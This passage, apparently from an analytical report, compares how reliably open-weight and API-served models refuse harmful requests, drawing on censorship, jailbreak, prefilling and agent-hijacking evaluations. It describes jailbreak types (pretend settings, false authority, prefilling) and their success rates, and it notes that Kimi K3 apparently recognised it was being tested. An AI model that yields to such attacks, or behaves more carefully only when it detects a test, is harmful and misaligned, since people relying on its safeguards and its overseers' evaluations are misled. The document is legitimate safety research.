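R1's behaviour without the filter can test whether DeepSeek left refusals to it. If DeepSeek had done so consistently, the unfiltered model would answer political questions as readily as it answers many harmful ones.

*R1dacted* reports the opposite. The researchers took 96 sensitive subjects, drawn mainly from an archive of articles that Chinese censors had removed, and had a language model write 30 questions on each. They counted an answer as censored if R1 skipped its reasoning and either refused or gave a stock answer favourable to China. R1 did this for every question on 66 subjects and for more than 90% of the questions on 86. The Great Leap Forward had one of the lowest censorship rates, at two-thirds.

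Few of these answers are refusals in the usual sense. The researchers also collected about 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but three other models did not flag as unsafe. R1 gave a stock answer to 97.3% of them and openly refused only 2.7%, so a test that counted only refusals would miss nearly all of this censorship. For example, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan had always been part of China.

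The censorship also depends on the language and the task. When the researchers translated the 10,030 questions, R1 censored 99.6% in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. It showed no censorship when asked to summarise or translate sensitive articles. Qiu and colleagues found much less suppression when they asked R1, mostly in Chinese, to comment on censored topics through DeepSeek's API, and the form of the request may help explain why. R1 wrote a reasoning trace for every prompt that the API did not block or leave blank. In 72 cases, or 11%, the final answer contained none of the topic's key words.

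Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 conversations. DeepSeek's model refused about 36% of the Chinese-language prompts, and GPT-4o refused none. Because they used the API, the 36% may include prompts blocked by a filter as well as prompts the model itself refused.

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) shows that the access route can affect whether a question is refused. Moonshot's own API refused 20 questions to its Kimi K2.6 model as "high risk", but accepted the same questions when the researchers sent them through another company. Three DeepSeek models also refused five ordinary questions about the drinks company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by China's leader, Xi Jinping. R1's weights could summarise sensitive articles, so a filter is a likely cause of those refusals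 too.

Chinese models also treat the same request differently depending on the country involved. Liu and colleagues wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. The four Chinese models, one of them from DeepSeek, refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in invented places. General caution cannot explain such a large difference. Kimi, for instance, gave a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused to give one for Chinese cities. The four American models showed a smaller version of the same pattern, refusing 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set in the foreign democracy.

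### What this says about DeepSeek's priorities

R1 gave harmful answers to 30% of HarmBench's plain requests in *Thoughtology*, but it avoided nearly all of the political questions in *R1dacted*. DeepSeek could therefore produce a model that reliably avoided a whole class of questions without a filter. This is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek leaving all refusals to the deployer, or believing that refusals in open weights are pointless.

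*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) offers some support for the idea that DeepSeek's developers cared more about politics than about crime. Between July and September 2025, DeepSeek declined 2.5% of the study's English prompts, compared with 1.2% for GPT-5 and 3.9% for GPT-4.1, so it was not unusually strict overall. Sensitive Chinese topics were its leading category of refusals.

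However, political avoidance may be easier to teach than refusal of harmful requests. *R1dacted* added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a small Qwen model on them. The model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its mathematics and science scores barely fell. A name such as Taiwan or Tiananmen makes the subject easy to recognise. Harmful requests vary much more, and many closely resemble innocent ones, so the same amount of training would probably achieve less. R1's high rate of political avoidance is evidence of a deliberate choice, but it does not show how much effort DeepSeek put into it.

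DeepSeek trained the distilled models on samples from R1's third training stage, and they censored no more than 0.3% of the 10,030 questions. This suggests that the samples contained few political examples and that R1 learned most of its political answers in the final stage, the only one with safety rewards. If so, that short stage was enough to teach R1 to avoid some subjects almost completely. This is a guess, because DeepSeek may instead have removed political examples before training the distilled models.

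Chinese law alone cannot explain where DeepSeek put the restrictions. Alibaba is under the same rules, but its open-weight QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to R1, because the researchers chose questions that R1 had failed to answer. Still, they found QwQ much stricter through Alibaba's web service than when they ran it locally. Alibaba seems to have met its obligations mostly through the service, while DeepSeek also put restrictions into the model.

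There is also no good evidence that Chinese developers in general favour political refusals over other kinds. Liu and colleagues compared requests for help with authoritarian acts, such as manipulating an election, with other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for the political requests. But when they reassigned the "Chinese" and "American" labels among the eight models in every possible way, 24% of the arrangements gave a difference at least that large. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini removed the effect.

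DeepSeek's documents show that its filter enforces local laws and policies, but they do not explain the political answers trained into R1's weights. *DeepSeek for healthcare* notes that neither the initial technical report nor any other public document described the training behind these answers. Compliance with Chinese law is the most likely motive for that training, but this is an inference from R1's behaviour and the rules DeepSeek faced.

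It is even less certain why DeepSeek trained R1 only lightly against crime and violence. It may have trusted its filter, hurried to release the model or given reasoning a higher priority. Its only published reason for keeping the final phase of reward training short is to avoid reward hacking, a technical problem unrelated to who should guard against misuse.

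## Does the gap follow the line between open and closed models?

DeepSeek's priorities may explain R1's weak refusals but not the behavior of other open-weight models. If publishing weights made a model refuse less, other open-weight models would resemble R1 and API-served models would not. Tests from 2025 and 2026 found exceptions on both sides. In one test, more than 200 jailbreaks succeeded against each of two API-served models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In another, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi and Anthropic's Claude ranked as the safest of 27 models.

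### CAISI's test of DeepSeek in September 2025

The most quoted comparison after Cisco's is *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which CAISI is part of. It describes tests of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were API-served, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS was open-weight.

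In the jailbreak test, CAISI combined "overtly malicious requests" with a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 responded to 94% of the requests, and the "U.S. reference models" responded to 8%. NIST calls R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so R1 and V3.1 presumably did no better.

The release gives no rate for the same requests without the jailbreak, so the 94% doesn't show how R1-0528 responds to plain requests. R1-0528 scored 30% on the plain requests in *FlagEval Findings Report*, but that test used different requests and a different judge.

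NIST also reported that agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions "designed to derail them from user tasks". This agent hijacking test measures whether a model working for an honest user obeys someone else, so a model could do badly on it and still refuse harmful requests from its user.

How CAISI ran the models affects what the 94% and 8% mean. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) says that CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the vendors' APIs. This could be true of DeepSeek's models and GPT-OSS but not of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are not public. If CAISI used the same set-up as in its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, the 94% is for a self-hosted copy without filters, while most of the American results are for complete services, including any filters.

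DeepSeek's own results fit that reading. Under jailbreaks, R1's unsafe rate was 85.9% without the company's filter, which is close to CAISI's figure, and 4.3% with the filter.

### OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS

GPT-OSS is the most informative model in CAISI's comparison because it is open-weight like R1 but made by OpenAI, whose API-served models refuse harmful requests well. Its score could show how much protection OpenAI's training gives a model that anyone can download.

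NIST's release doesn't report that score separately or specify which American models the 8% covers. If the 8% is a simple average of all four, GPT-OSS responded to at most 32% of the requests (4 × 8%), and only if the other three refused every one. Even that would be about a third of R1-0528's rate. Ticong gave a range of 5% to 12% for the American models, which would put GPT-OSS at 12% at most if the range includes it. But her range for DeepSeek, 95% to 100%, doesn't quite match the official 94%, so her ranges are weak evidence. If the 8% excludes GPT-OSS, it isn't evidence about American open-weight models.

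Other tests of GPT-OSS gave mixed results. The 20-billion-parameter version complied with harmful prompts least often of the four open-weight models that Ri and colleagues tested, but it also refused many harmless ones.

The 120-billion-parameter version did much worse as an agent, using software tools to carry out tasks. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), direct attacks on it succeeded 70.0% of the time and indirect attacks 32.8%. Its failure rate on generating illegal content was only 25.0%. It more often went along with tasks such as stealing credentials or weakening access permissions when they were framed as legitimate work. OpenAI's o3 showed a similar sensitivity to wording.

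Every proprietary model in that study did better than GPT-OSS, including GPT-5.2, which is also from OpenAI and ran in the same agent software. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* concludes that open-weight models are generally less safe than proprietary ones, and attributes the difference to safety training. Results from one open-weight model are weak support for such a broad conclusion. GPT-5.2 is also newer than GPT-OSS, and any filters around it would have contributed to its score.

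Publishing a model's weights does not by itself change its answers. The same weights, run with the same settings, produce the same mix of refusals and compliance on OpenAI's servers as on a rented machine. Openness can matter because a self-hosted copy lacks the provider's filter, because users can alter the weights, or because it may affect how much safety training the developer considers worthwhile. GPT-OSS is evidence that a developer can publish weights and still train the model to refuse many harmful requests that are stated plainly. Its results as an agent suggest that those refusals may not carry over to harmful tasks described as legitimate.

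### API-served models that are easy to jailbreak

The non-profit FAR.AI tested only API-served models in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). It combined publicly known techniques into 1,500 jailbreaks. Software assembled 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The jailbreaks were tested on requests about five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. A jailbreak counted as "universal" if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject.

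| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert ones | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The cost is an estimate of what an attacker would pay for API use while trying the random jailbreaks one by one, and for Claude and GPT it is a lower bound. If 0.3% of random jailbreaks worked on a model, a tester would still find none in 1,000 tries about 5% of the time, since 0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05.

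These counts probably understate how many jailbreaks succeeded. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the automatic judges had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failed ones as successful.

Without a jailbreak, all the models declined almost every request about chemical weapons and explosives. Their developers had evidently trained them, or their filters, to recognise such requests, but Grok and Gemini were still weak against jailbreaks. On StrongREJECT, Alibaba's open-weight QwQ-32B also resisted plain requests but was weak against jailbreaks.

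FAR.AI's 385 is the number of jailbreaks that worked on most requests, while CAISI's 94% is the share of requests that one technique got answered. The two figures therefore can't show whether Grok 4.5 or R1-0528 is easier to jailbreak, but they do show that a moderately determined attacker can expect to jailbreak either one.

Multi-turn attacks also succeeded against some API-served models. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 18.10% of the time with a single prompt and 73.35% over several turns. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68%. Multi-turn success rates across all 15 API-served models ranged from 7.9% to 88.3%. This mostly overlaps with the range of about 26% to 93% that Chang and colleagues had found for eight open-weight models, including GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek V3.1. The best API-served model did better than the best open-weight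 one, but Gemini 3 Pro's rate was well inside the open-weight range. The two studies may differ in their prompts.

A setting can matter as much as the choice of model. Turning on reasoning lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast by 44.83 percentage points. A customer who turns reasoning off to save money therefore gets a much less robust service under the same name.

OpenAI's models also differ greatly from one another. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested seven closed and three open-weight models on 430 software flaws. Each model had to analyse each flaw, then write a proof of concept (a program that demonstrates the flaw), and finally write a working exploit. Five of the closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, refused every proof of concept and every exploit. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model of the same generation, refused only 41 of the 430 proofs of concept. These were 6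 of the 157 that the benchmark rates lower-risk and 35 of the 273 it rates higher-risk.

Terra's result is partly good, because security professionals need proofs of concept to test and repair software. By the benchmark's standard, a model should write the 157 lower-risk ones, and Terra wrote 151 of them. The five strict models wrote none. GPT-6 Astra, the best of those five, refused all 703 risky requests but answered only 425 of the 587 acceptable ones. Terra's failure was on the higher-risk proofs of concept, of which it wrote 238 out of 273.

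### Did CAISI have an interest in the result?

The weak results for Grok and Gemini are also relevant to whether CAISI's comparison was fair. The Commerce Department is responsible for promoting American industry, and *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, in Tom's Hardware, pointed out that NIST's job includes keeping the country industrially competitive. CAISI ran the evaluation under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs it to test Chinese models. In NIST's release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that "American AI dominates".

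Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls the evaluation a political hit piece. Hartford makes "uncensored" open-weight models, so he has a stake in the dispute. He mainly objects to the method because CAISI used private benchmarks that nobody else can check and didn't compare DeepSeek with other open models or earlier American ones. He also accuses NIST of confusing the privacy risks of DeepSeek's app with those of a local copy, which sends no data to China.

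The complaint about open models is wrong, since GPT-OSS was in the comparison. Hartford calls GPT-OSS-120B "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gives no data. He accepts the main result, that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than heavily safety-trained American ones, and attributes this to DeepSeek having spent less on safety training.

His point about comparators is much stronger if it concerns which American models CAISI chose. All four came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers whose models kept refusing in FAR.AI's test. Hansen noted in *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* that Grok was not included. CAISI also left out models from Google and Meta. Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o had complied with 96% and 86% of requests in Cisco's early test, so an American average that included such models would probably have been well above 8%. The phrase "U.S. reference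 models" is accurate, but NIST's headline finding that DeepSeek's models are more susceptible to jailbreaks "than U.S. models" is too broad.

Developers can't train their models on the questions in a private benchmark, but outsiders have to trust CAISI's account of the requests and the grading. In its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI stated that it had committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing results. This prevents it from choosing benchmarks that favor one side, but it could still choose models that do. NIST's 2025 release contains no such statement.

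CAISI's interest in the outcome is a poor reason to doubt that R1-0528 yields to a common jailbreak, since DeepSeek's own tests of unfiltered R1 gave a similar result. A gap of 86 points would also be far too large to attribute to chance, even in a test with only 30 requests per model, the number CAISI used in its 2026 cybersecurity test. CAISI also later reported a result favorable to a Chinese developer, finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cybersecurity requests with or without a jailbreak. The more serious risk of bias is in the choice of American models and the comparison of bare weights with filtered services.

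### Tech Against Terrorism's test of 27 models

When a test covers more models, its result depends less on which ones were chosen. In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists exploiting technology, reported a pilot test of 23 open-weight and four closed models from the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. The team tried each prompt once, with no jailbreak or follow-up, and graded nearly 2,500 answers, about 90 per model.

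The models fully refused in 57% of answers. In another 15%, they warned that the request was dangerous and then supplied the content anyway. A grader that looked only for refusal phrases might have counted those as refusals too and reported a rate of 72%. About a third of all answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would have found.

The pilot also provides evidence on how a request's stated purpose affects compliance, which earlier tests of R1 did not. The team wrote each request in three forms with the same technical content: one with an openly harmful purpose, one with no particular purpose, and one that claimed to be for research. Models complied with 17% of the requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of those that claimed research.

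Those averages include two models that third parties had altered to remove their refusals. These two complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model answered the same number of prompts and the altered models' compliance rates didn't change with the stated purpose, they added about 7 points to each average. For the other 25 models, claiming to be a researcher would then have more than tripled compliance, from about 11% to about 38%.

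Some of that increase may be deliberate, since developers want their models to help real researchers. But a model can't check whether a user is a researcher, and its answer is just as useful to someone who lies about it. Relying on the stated purpose therefore protects mainly against people who say they intend harm.

Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight family from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, ranked safest, and China's MiniMax came close behind. The team concluded that the main division was not between open and closed models. Falcon3's ranking gives this some support, because it shows that open-weight models don't always refuse badly. But the pilot included only four closed models, too few to estimate how closed models do on average. It also covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse that the team had listed, and it didn't cover jailbreaks, where R1 and Grok did worst.

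Refusal again depended heavily on the subject. Models refused about 80% of the requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about keeping an operation secret or planning it with AI agents. Developers seem to have concentrated on the most obvious dangers.

### Strong and weak refusals on both sides

Even open-weight models from the same developer can differ widely in how robustly they refuse. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale, a variant built for harder reasoning. Without a jailbreak, V3.2 gave violating answers to 0.33% of prompts and Speciale to 11.67%. Under jailbreaks, the rates were 9.60% and 45.33%. If the testers used DeepSeek's API, its filter may have lowered all four rates, but the filter would not easily explain so large a difference between the models.

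The table groups models by how well they refused in these tests. Because the rates come from different tests, they show only that each cell contains models and can't be used to rank models within a cell.

| | Strong refusals | Weak refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | DeepSeek-V3.2: 0.33% violations on plain prompts, 9.60% under jailbreaks (*ForesightSafety Bench*) | R1-0528: responded to 94% of requests under a common jailbreak (NIST) |
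| | Falcon3: joint safest of 27 on single prompts (Tech Against Terrorism) | GPT-OSS-120B as an agent: 70.0% of direct attacks succeeded (*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*) |
| API-served | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: no universal jailbreak among 1,500 (Timm and colleagues) | Grok 4.5: 385 of 500 expert jailbreaks were universal (Timm and colleagues) |
| | GPT-6 Astra: refused all 703 risky requests about software flaws (*CyberDualEval*) | Gemini 3 Pro: 73.35% of multi-turn attacks succeeded (Cisco) |

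The top left cell has the weakest evidence. Falcon3 was ranked only on plain requests and simple rewordings, and a model can do well on those but fail under a jailbreak, as Google's open-weight Gemma-2-9B did on HarmBench. No open-weight model in the table has been tested against FAR.AI's 1,500 jailbreaks, so it is possible that no open-weight model matches Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol under a sustained attack.

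Open and closed models may also differ on average. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, in which the agent should carry out one task and abstain from the other. The 11 closed models were 9.4 percentage points more accurate at abstaining than the six open-weight models (p = 0.037), but no better at acting when they should. Many of the tasks test judgement rather than refusal of harmful requests. The closed models also all came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the difference might have been smaller if Grok had been included.

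The claim that API-served models refuse better therefore holds for the best services from Anthropic and OpenAI, and perhaps weakly on average, but not as a general rule. Serving a model through an API lets its developer add filters and monitor use, but Google and SpaceXAI's models show that this doesn't guarantee stronger refusals. Even among well-defended models, robustness can change quickly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes two models released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for some kinds of request.

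Developers can replace an API-served model, an advantage that safety training cannot give an open-weight model. Ten of FAR.AI's expert jailbreaks were universal for biological requests on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI can withdraw the older version from its service, but DeepSeek cannot withdraw the copies of R1 that people have already downloaded or stop anyone from altering them.

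## Do later open-weight reasoning models refuse more reliably?

In May 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every plain harmful request from testers at FAR.AI, but each of the three simple jailbreaks they tried worked on nearly every request. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced in October, performed about the same, both on plain requests and under attack. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, resisted public jailbreaks better but never refused to help with hacking tasks that had no stated malicious purpose. Open-weight models have therefore come much closer to the best API-served models on plain requests, but there is little sign that they have done so under jailbreaks or in agent tasks.

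### Plain requests about weapons and hacking

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) asked V4-Pro about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and it gave no harmful answers. In *Thoughtology*, R1 had given harmful answers to 13 of the 28 plain requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs. The two studies used different requests and grading, but the drop from nearly half to none is probably mostly real. V4-Pro was tested through DeepSeek's official API, so a filter could have produced some of its refusals.

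*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests. FAR.AI had found in July that four API-served models also declined almost every plain request about chemical weapons and explosives. Little difference remains between Kimi K3.1 Pro and those models on openly dangerous requests.

The GLM-5.2 results are better evidence about training because CAISI ran the downloaded weights without added filters, so every refusal came from the model. CAISI asked the model for help with 30 offensive hacking tasks, including writing malicious code and getting past security software, and each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI showed the exact rates only in charts, and 30 requests are too few to establish a very low compliance rate, since a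 model that refused all 30 could still have a true compliance rate of about 12%.

GLM did worse on biology. It answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. Filters could explain much of this gap, because the American models had their developers' filters switched on and Anthropic's classifiers focus mainly on biological weapons. CAISI graded how fully the models answered but not whether the answers were correct, so it is unclear how much practical help GLM gave.

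*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports similarly high refusal rates for another family of open models, though the figures come from the models' own developers. The largest model, with 375 billion parameters, scored 97.6% across 23 tests of refusing harmful content, higher than Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The smallest, with 0.9 billion, scored 87.3%. This difference matters for self-hosting because most people's computers can run only small models. On a separate set of safety questions about the United Arab Emirates, Kimi K3 and V4-Flash each refused 96.0%, and the largest K2-Horizon model refused 99.5%.

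These results may overstate how often the models refuse in ordinary use. Anzen Research's audit of Kimi K3 found that the model almost always recognised it was being tested. A model that notices this might be more careful than it would be with a real user. The tests also focus on weapons and hacking, the subjects developers are most likely to train for. Models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot were much less strict about less obvious dangers, such as keeping an operation secret.

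A model with a high refusal rate can also refuse harmless requests. The K2-Horizon developers found that their model refused harmless requests more often than Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests on the same subjects that it answers. The index gives more weight to the refusals and covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. Like CAISI, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, so its scores don't isolate the effect of training.

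### Simple rewordings

It is harder to tell whether the gap has narrowed for simple rewordings, because none of these tests gave current open-weight and API-served models several versions of the same requests that differed only in tense, language or stated purpose.

Later models had little gap to close on translated requests, since unfiltered R1 scored within about a point of GPT-4o across 50 languages in DeepSeek's 2025 tests. A user's stated purpose is more likely to be a weakness. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, models were much more compliant when the user claimed to be a researcher, but the pilot included too few closed models to show whether they are less easily swayed.

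One of FAR.AI's successful attacks on V4-Pro used a false claim of authority, similar to the appeals to authority in *AIR-BENCH Live*. This is only weak evidence about how the model responds to simple appeals, because the testers spent about 45 minutes developing the attack, which makes it a jailbreak. V4-Pro might still refuse a user who simply adds "I'm a doctor" to a request.

Multi-turn safety tests are another partial substitute. In the K2-Horizon developers' tests, their largest model scored 97.0% for safety over several turns and Kimi K3 scored 97.5%. Cisco's multi-turn attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.4. This difference is weak evidence that the open-weight models are safer, because Cisco was trying to break the models it tested, and a fixed set of conversations is probably easier to withstand.

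### Three jailbreaks for DeepSeek-V4-Pro

FAR.AI's attacks on V4-Pro needed no expertise in machine learning. The table gives their general type, the time an attacker would need, and the overall success rate Struppek and colleagues measured.

| Type of attack | Attacker's time | Success rate | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pretend setting without the usual rules | About 15 minutes | 100% | The user's message |
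| A false claim of authority | About 45 minutes | 99.6% | The message and the system prompt |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% | The message, the system prompt and the start of the answer |

Success rates were between 98% and 100% in every subject area. V4-Pro also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming while jailbroken, even though jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, as StrongREJECT found with older models. CAISI (2026) judged V4-Pro about as capable as GPT-5, so a successful jailbreak gives an attacker a stronger assistant than R1 was.

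For the first attack, FAR.AI used the same text on V4-Pro that someone had posted on social media to attack an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek's changes between the two models did not fix this weakness.

The API's filter did not stop the attacks either. A filter as effective as the one in DeepSeek's own tests of R1 would have blocked most of the harmful answers. DeepSeek may run a lighter filter on its API than the one it described, or may have changed the system since then. The attacks may also have avoided the keywords that trigger a review. Qiu and colleagues' tests in early 2025 are consistent with a lighter filter, because the API rarely blocked their politically sensitive prompts.

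The filter's failure also suggests that V4-Pro's refusals of plain requests came mostly from the model. The public jailbreak is a fixed text that an attacker can reuse with any request. A filter that blocked plain requests because of their wording would probably have caught the same wording inside the jailbreak, although the added text could mislead a filter that judges the whole message. Running the same requests on a self-hosted copy would settle the question.

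### What DeepSeek can and cannot patch

A developer that serves its model through an API can stop a known jailbreak by blocking the text with a filter or by retraining and replacing the model. A filter takes little time to add but may miss a slightly altered version. DeepSeek could have taken either step before FAR.AI's test, but the public jailbreak still worked every time.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) proposed a minimum standard for safeguards, using only defences that other developers already have in their services. DeepSeek could adopt some of these on its API.

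DeepSeek cannot update copies of its weights that people have already downloaded. It can publish safer weights, but someone who wants harmful answers has no reason to switch to them. A jailbreak that works on the current weights will therefore keep working on those copies indefinitely, even if DeepSeek fixes the problem in its next model.

### Writing the start of the answer

Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine used an attack of the third type on Kimi K3.1 Pro, supplying the same short opening for each of its answers. The model then gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The attack worked in every subject area they tested.

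This type of attack, called prefilling, works because a model chooses each token based on all the text before it, including its own answer so far. A refusal usually begins in the first few words of an answer. If the attacker has already written those words and they sound like agreement, the most natural continuation is to keep helping. Safety training probably contains many examples of refusing at the start of an answer and far fewer of starting to comply and then stopping.

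A developer can prevent prefilling attacks on its API by not letting users write part of the model's answer. DeepSeek's API did let them, so its exposure to the attack was partly DeepSeek's choice. A developer can't block prefilling on a self-hosted copy, because the user controls all the text that the model continues, so the model itself has to be able to stop and refuse partway through an answer. Publishing the weights therefore removes a defence against prefilling, even if the developer's safety training is as good as anyone else's.

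### GLM-5.2 under public jailbreaks

GLM-5.2 is the main sign of progress among the open-weight models. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on its set of hacking requests and reported the most effective one for each model. This favours the attacker, yet GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI estimated detail by counting the relevant keywords in each answer, which is rough but would usually detect a full set of instructions.

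In biology, GLM complied more often than the American models with and without a jailbreak. CAISI called GLM "moderately robust" in both subjects and thought it might be harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

A determined attacker might still get past GLM's refusals. Z.ai could have trained GLM against well-known public jailbreaks, much as OpenAI had two years to deal with the old ones that KELA used on R1. In its jailbreak test, CAISI used only single messages and didn't search for a new attack designed for GLM.

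CAISI did use software to search for new attacks in its agent hijacking test, which hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 public attacks hijacked GLM. In the software search, GLM withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models. This is only indirect evidence about refusals, but it suggests that testing with public attacks alone can overstate a model's robustness.

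### How the API-served models compare

FAR.AI's leaderboard is the closest comparison for V4-Pro. All three attacks on V4-Pro would easily count as universal by the leaderboard's standard, but none of its 1,500 jailbreaks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI may have used different requests and attacks in the two tests, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. V4-Pro's results look much more like those of the API-served Grok 4.5, against which most of the expert jailbreaks worked.

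Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, publishes figures for newer API-served models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The benchmarks consist of requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, made in single messages and in longer conversations. The table shows the chance that one attempt succeeds.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
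| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Astra's 1.4% and V4-Pro's 100% measure different things, so they don't show that V4-Pro is about 70 times as easy to jailbreak. Gray Swan's rate is an average over attempts, including attacks that rarely work on the model tested, while FAR.AI reported three attacks that work well. A model could have one jailbreak that always succeeds and still have a low average if the other attacks fail.

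A public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026 illustrates the difference. Participants attacked 24 models. Their attempts succeeded 11.4% of the time against the easiest model to break, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and 0.3% of the time against the hardest, GPT-6.1 Terra. Even if someone found an attack that nearly always worked on Nemotron, many failed attempts by other participants would have kept the average success rate low.

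Even at Astra's 1.4% rate, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI can make this harder by suspending the accounts of users who keep trying, but DeepSeek cannot do this to someone running V4-Pro on their own hardware.

Open-weight models have made little clear progress against jailbreaks relative to the best API-served models. R1-0528 responded to 94% of CAISI's requests under a common jailbreak in 2025, and V4-Pro and K3.1 Pro were just as vulnerable to simple attacks in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their defences over the same period, so the gap may have grown. GLM-5.2 shows that an open-weight model can at least resist many attacks already in circulation.

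### Hacking tasks without a stated motive

GLM stopped refusing when CAISI no longer stated a malicious purpose. It refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it from ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark based on known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. In each task, the model works as an agent, receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can. With only ten tasks, GLM's true refusal rate could be as high as about 31%, but it clearly did not refuse such work as a rule.

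Some of this willingness is reasonable, since security teams write exploits to find out how serious a flaw is. But a criminal can make the same request without stating a motive. GPT-OSS-120B had a similar weakness when acting as an agent.

Most of the closed models in *CyberDualEval* were much stricter and refused every exploit, though at a cost to honest users.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found the same weakness in a stronger open-weight model. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network. The network test had 32 steps, about 20 computers and no active defenders. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the most capable American models averaged step 28.5.

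These scores don't measure whether the American models would refuse. The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to test their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. CAISI had kept the American models' filters on in its safeguard tests of GLM. A reader who combined the two assessments might think that American models refuse hacking tasks less often than they do.

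The institutes' tests of K3 also differ from a test of a self-hosted copy. The institutes first published their results on 23 July 2026, four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. They say K3's "hosting setup" limited which tests they could run, but they do not describe that setup. If Moonshot's filter was active, it did not stop the work, and a downloaded copy without the filter would be at least as likely to comply.

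### Removing knowledge instead of adding refusals

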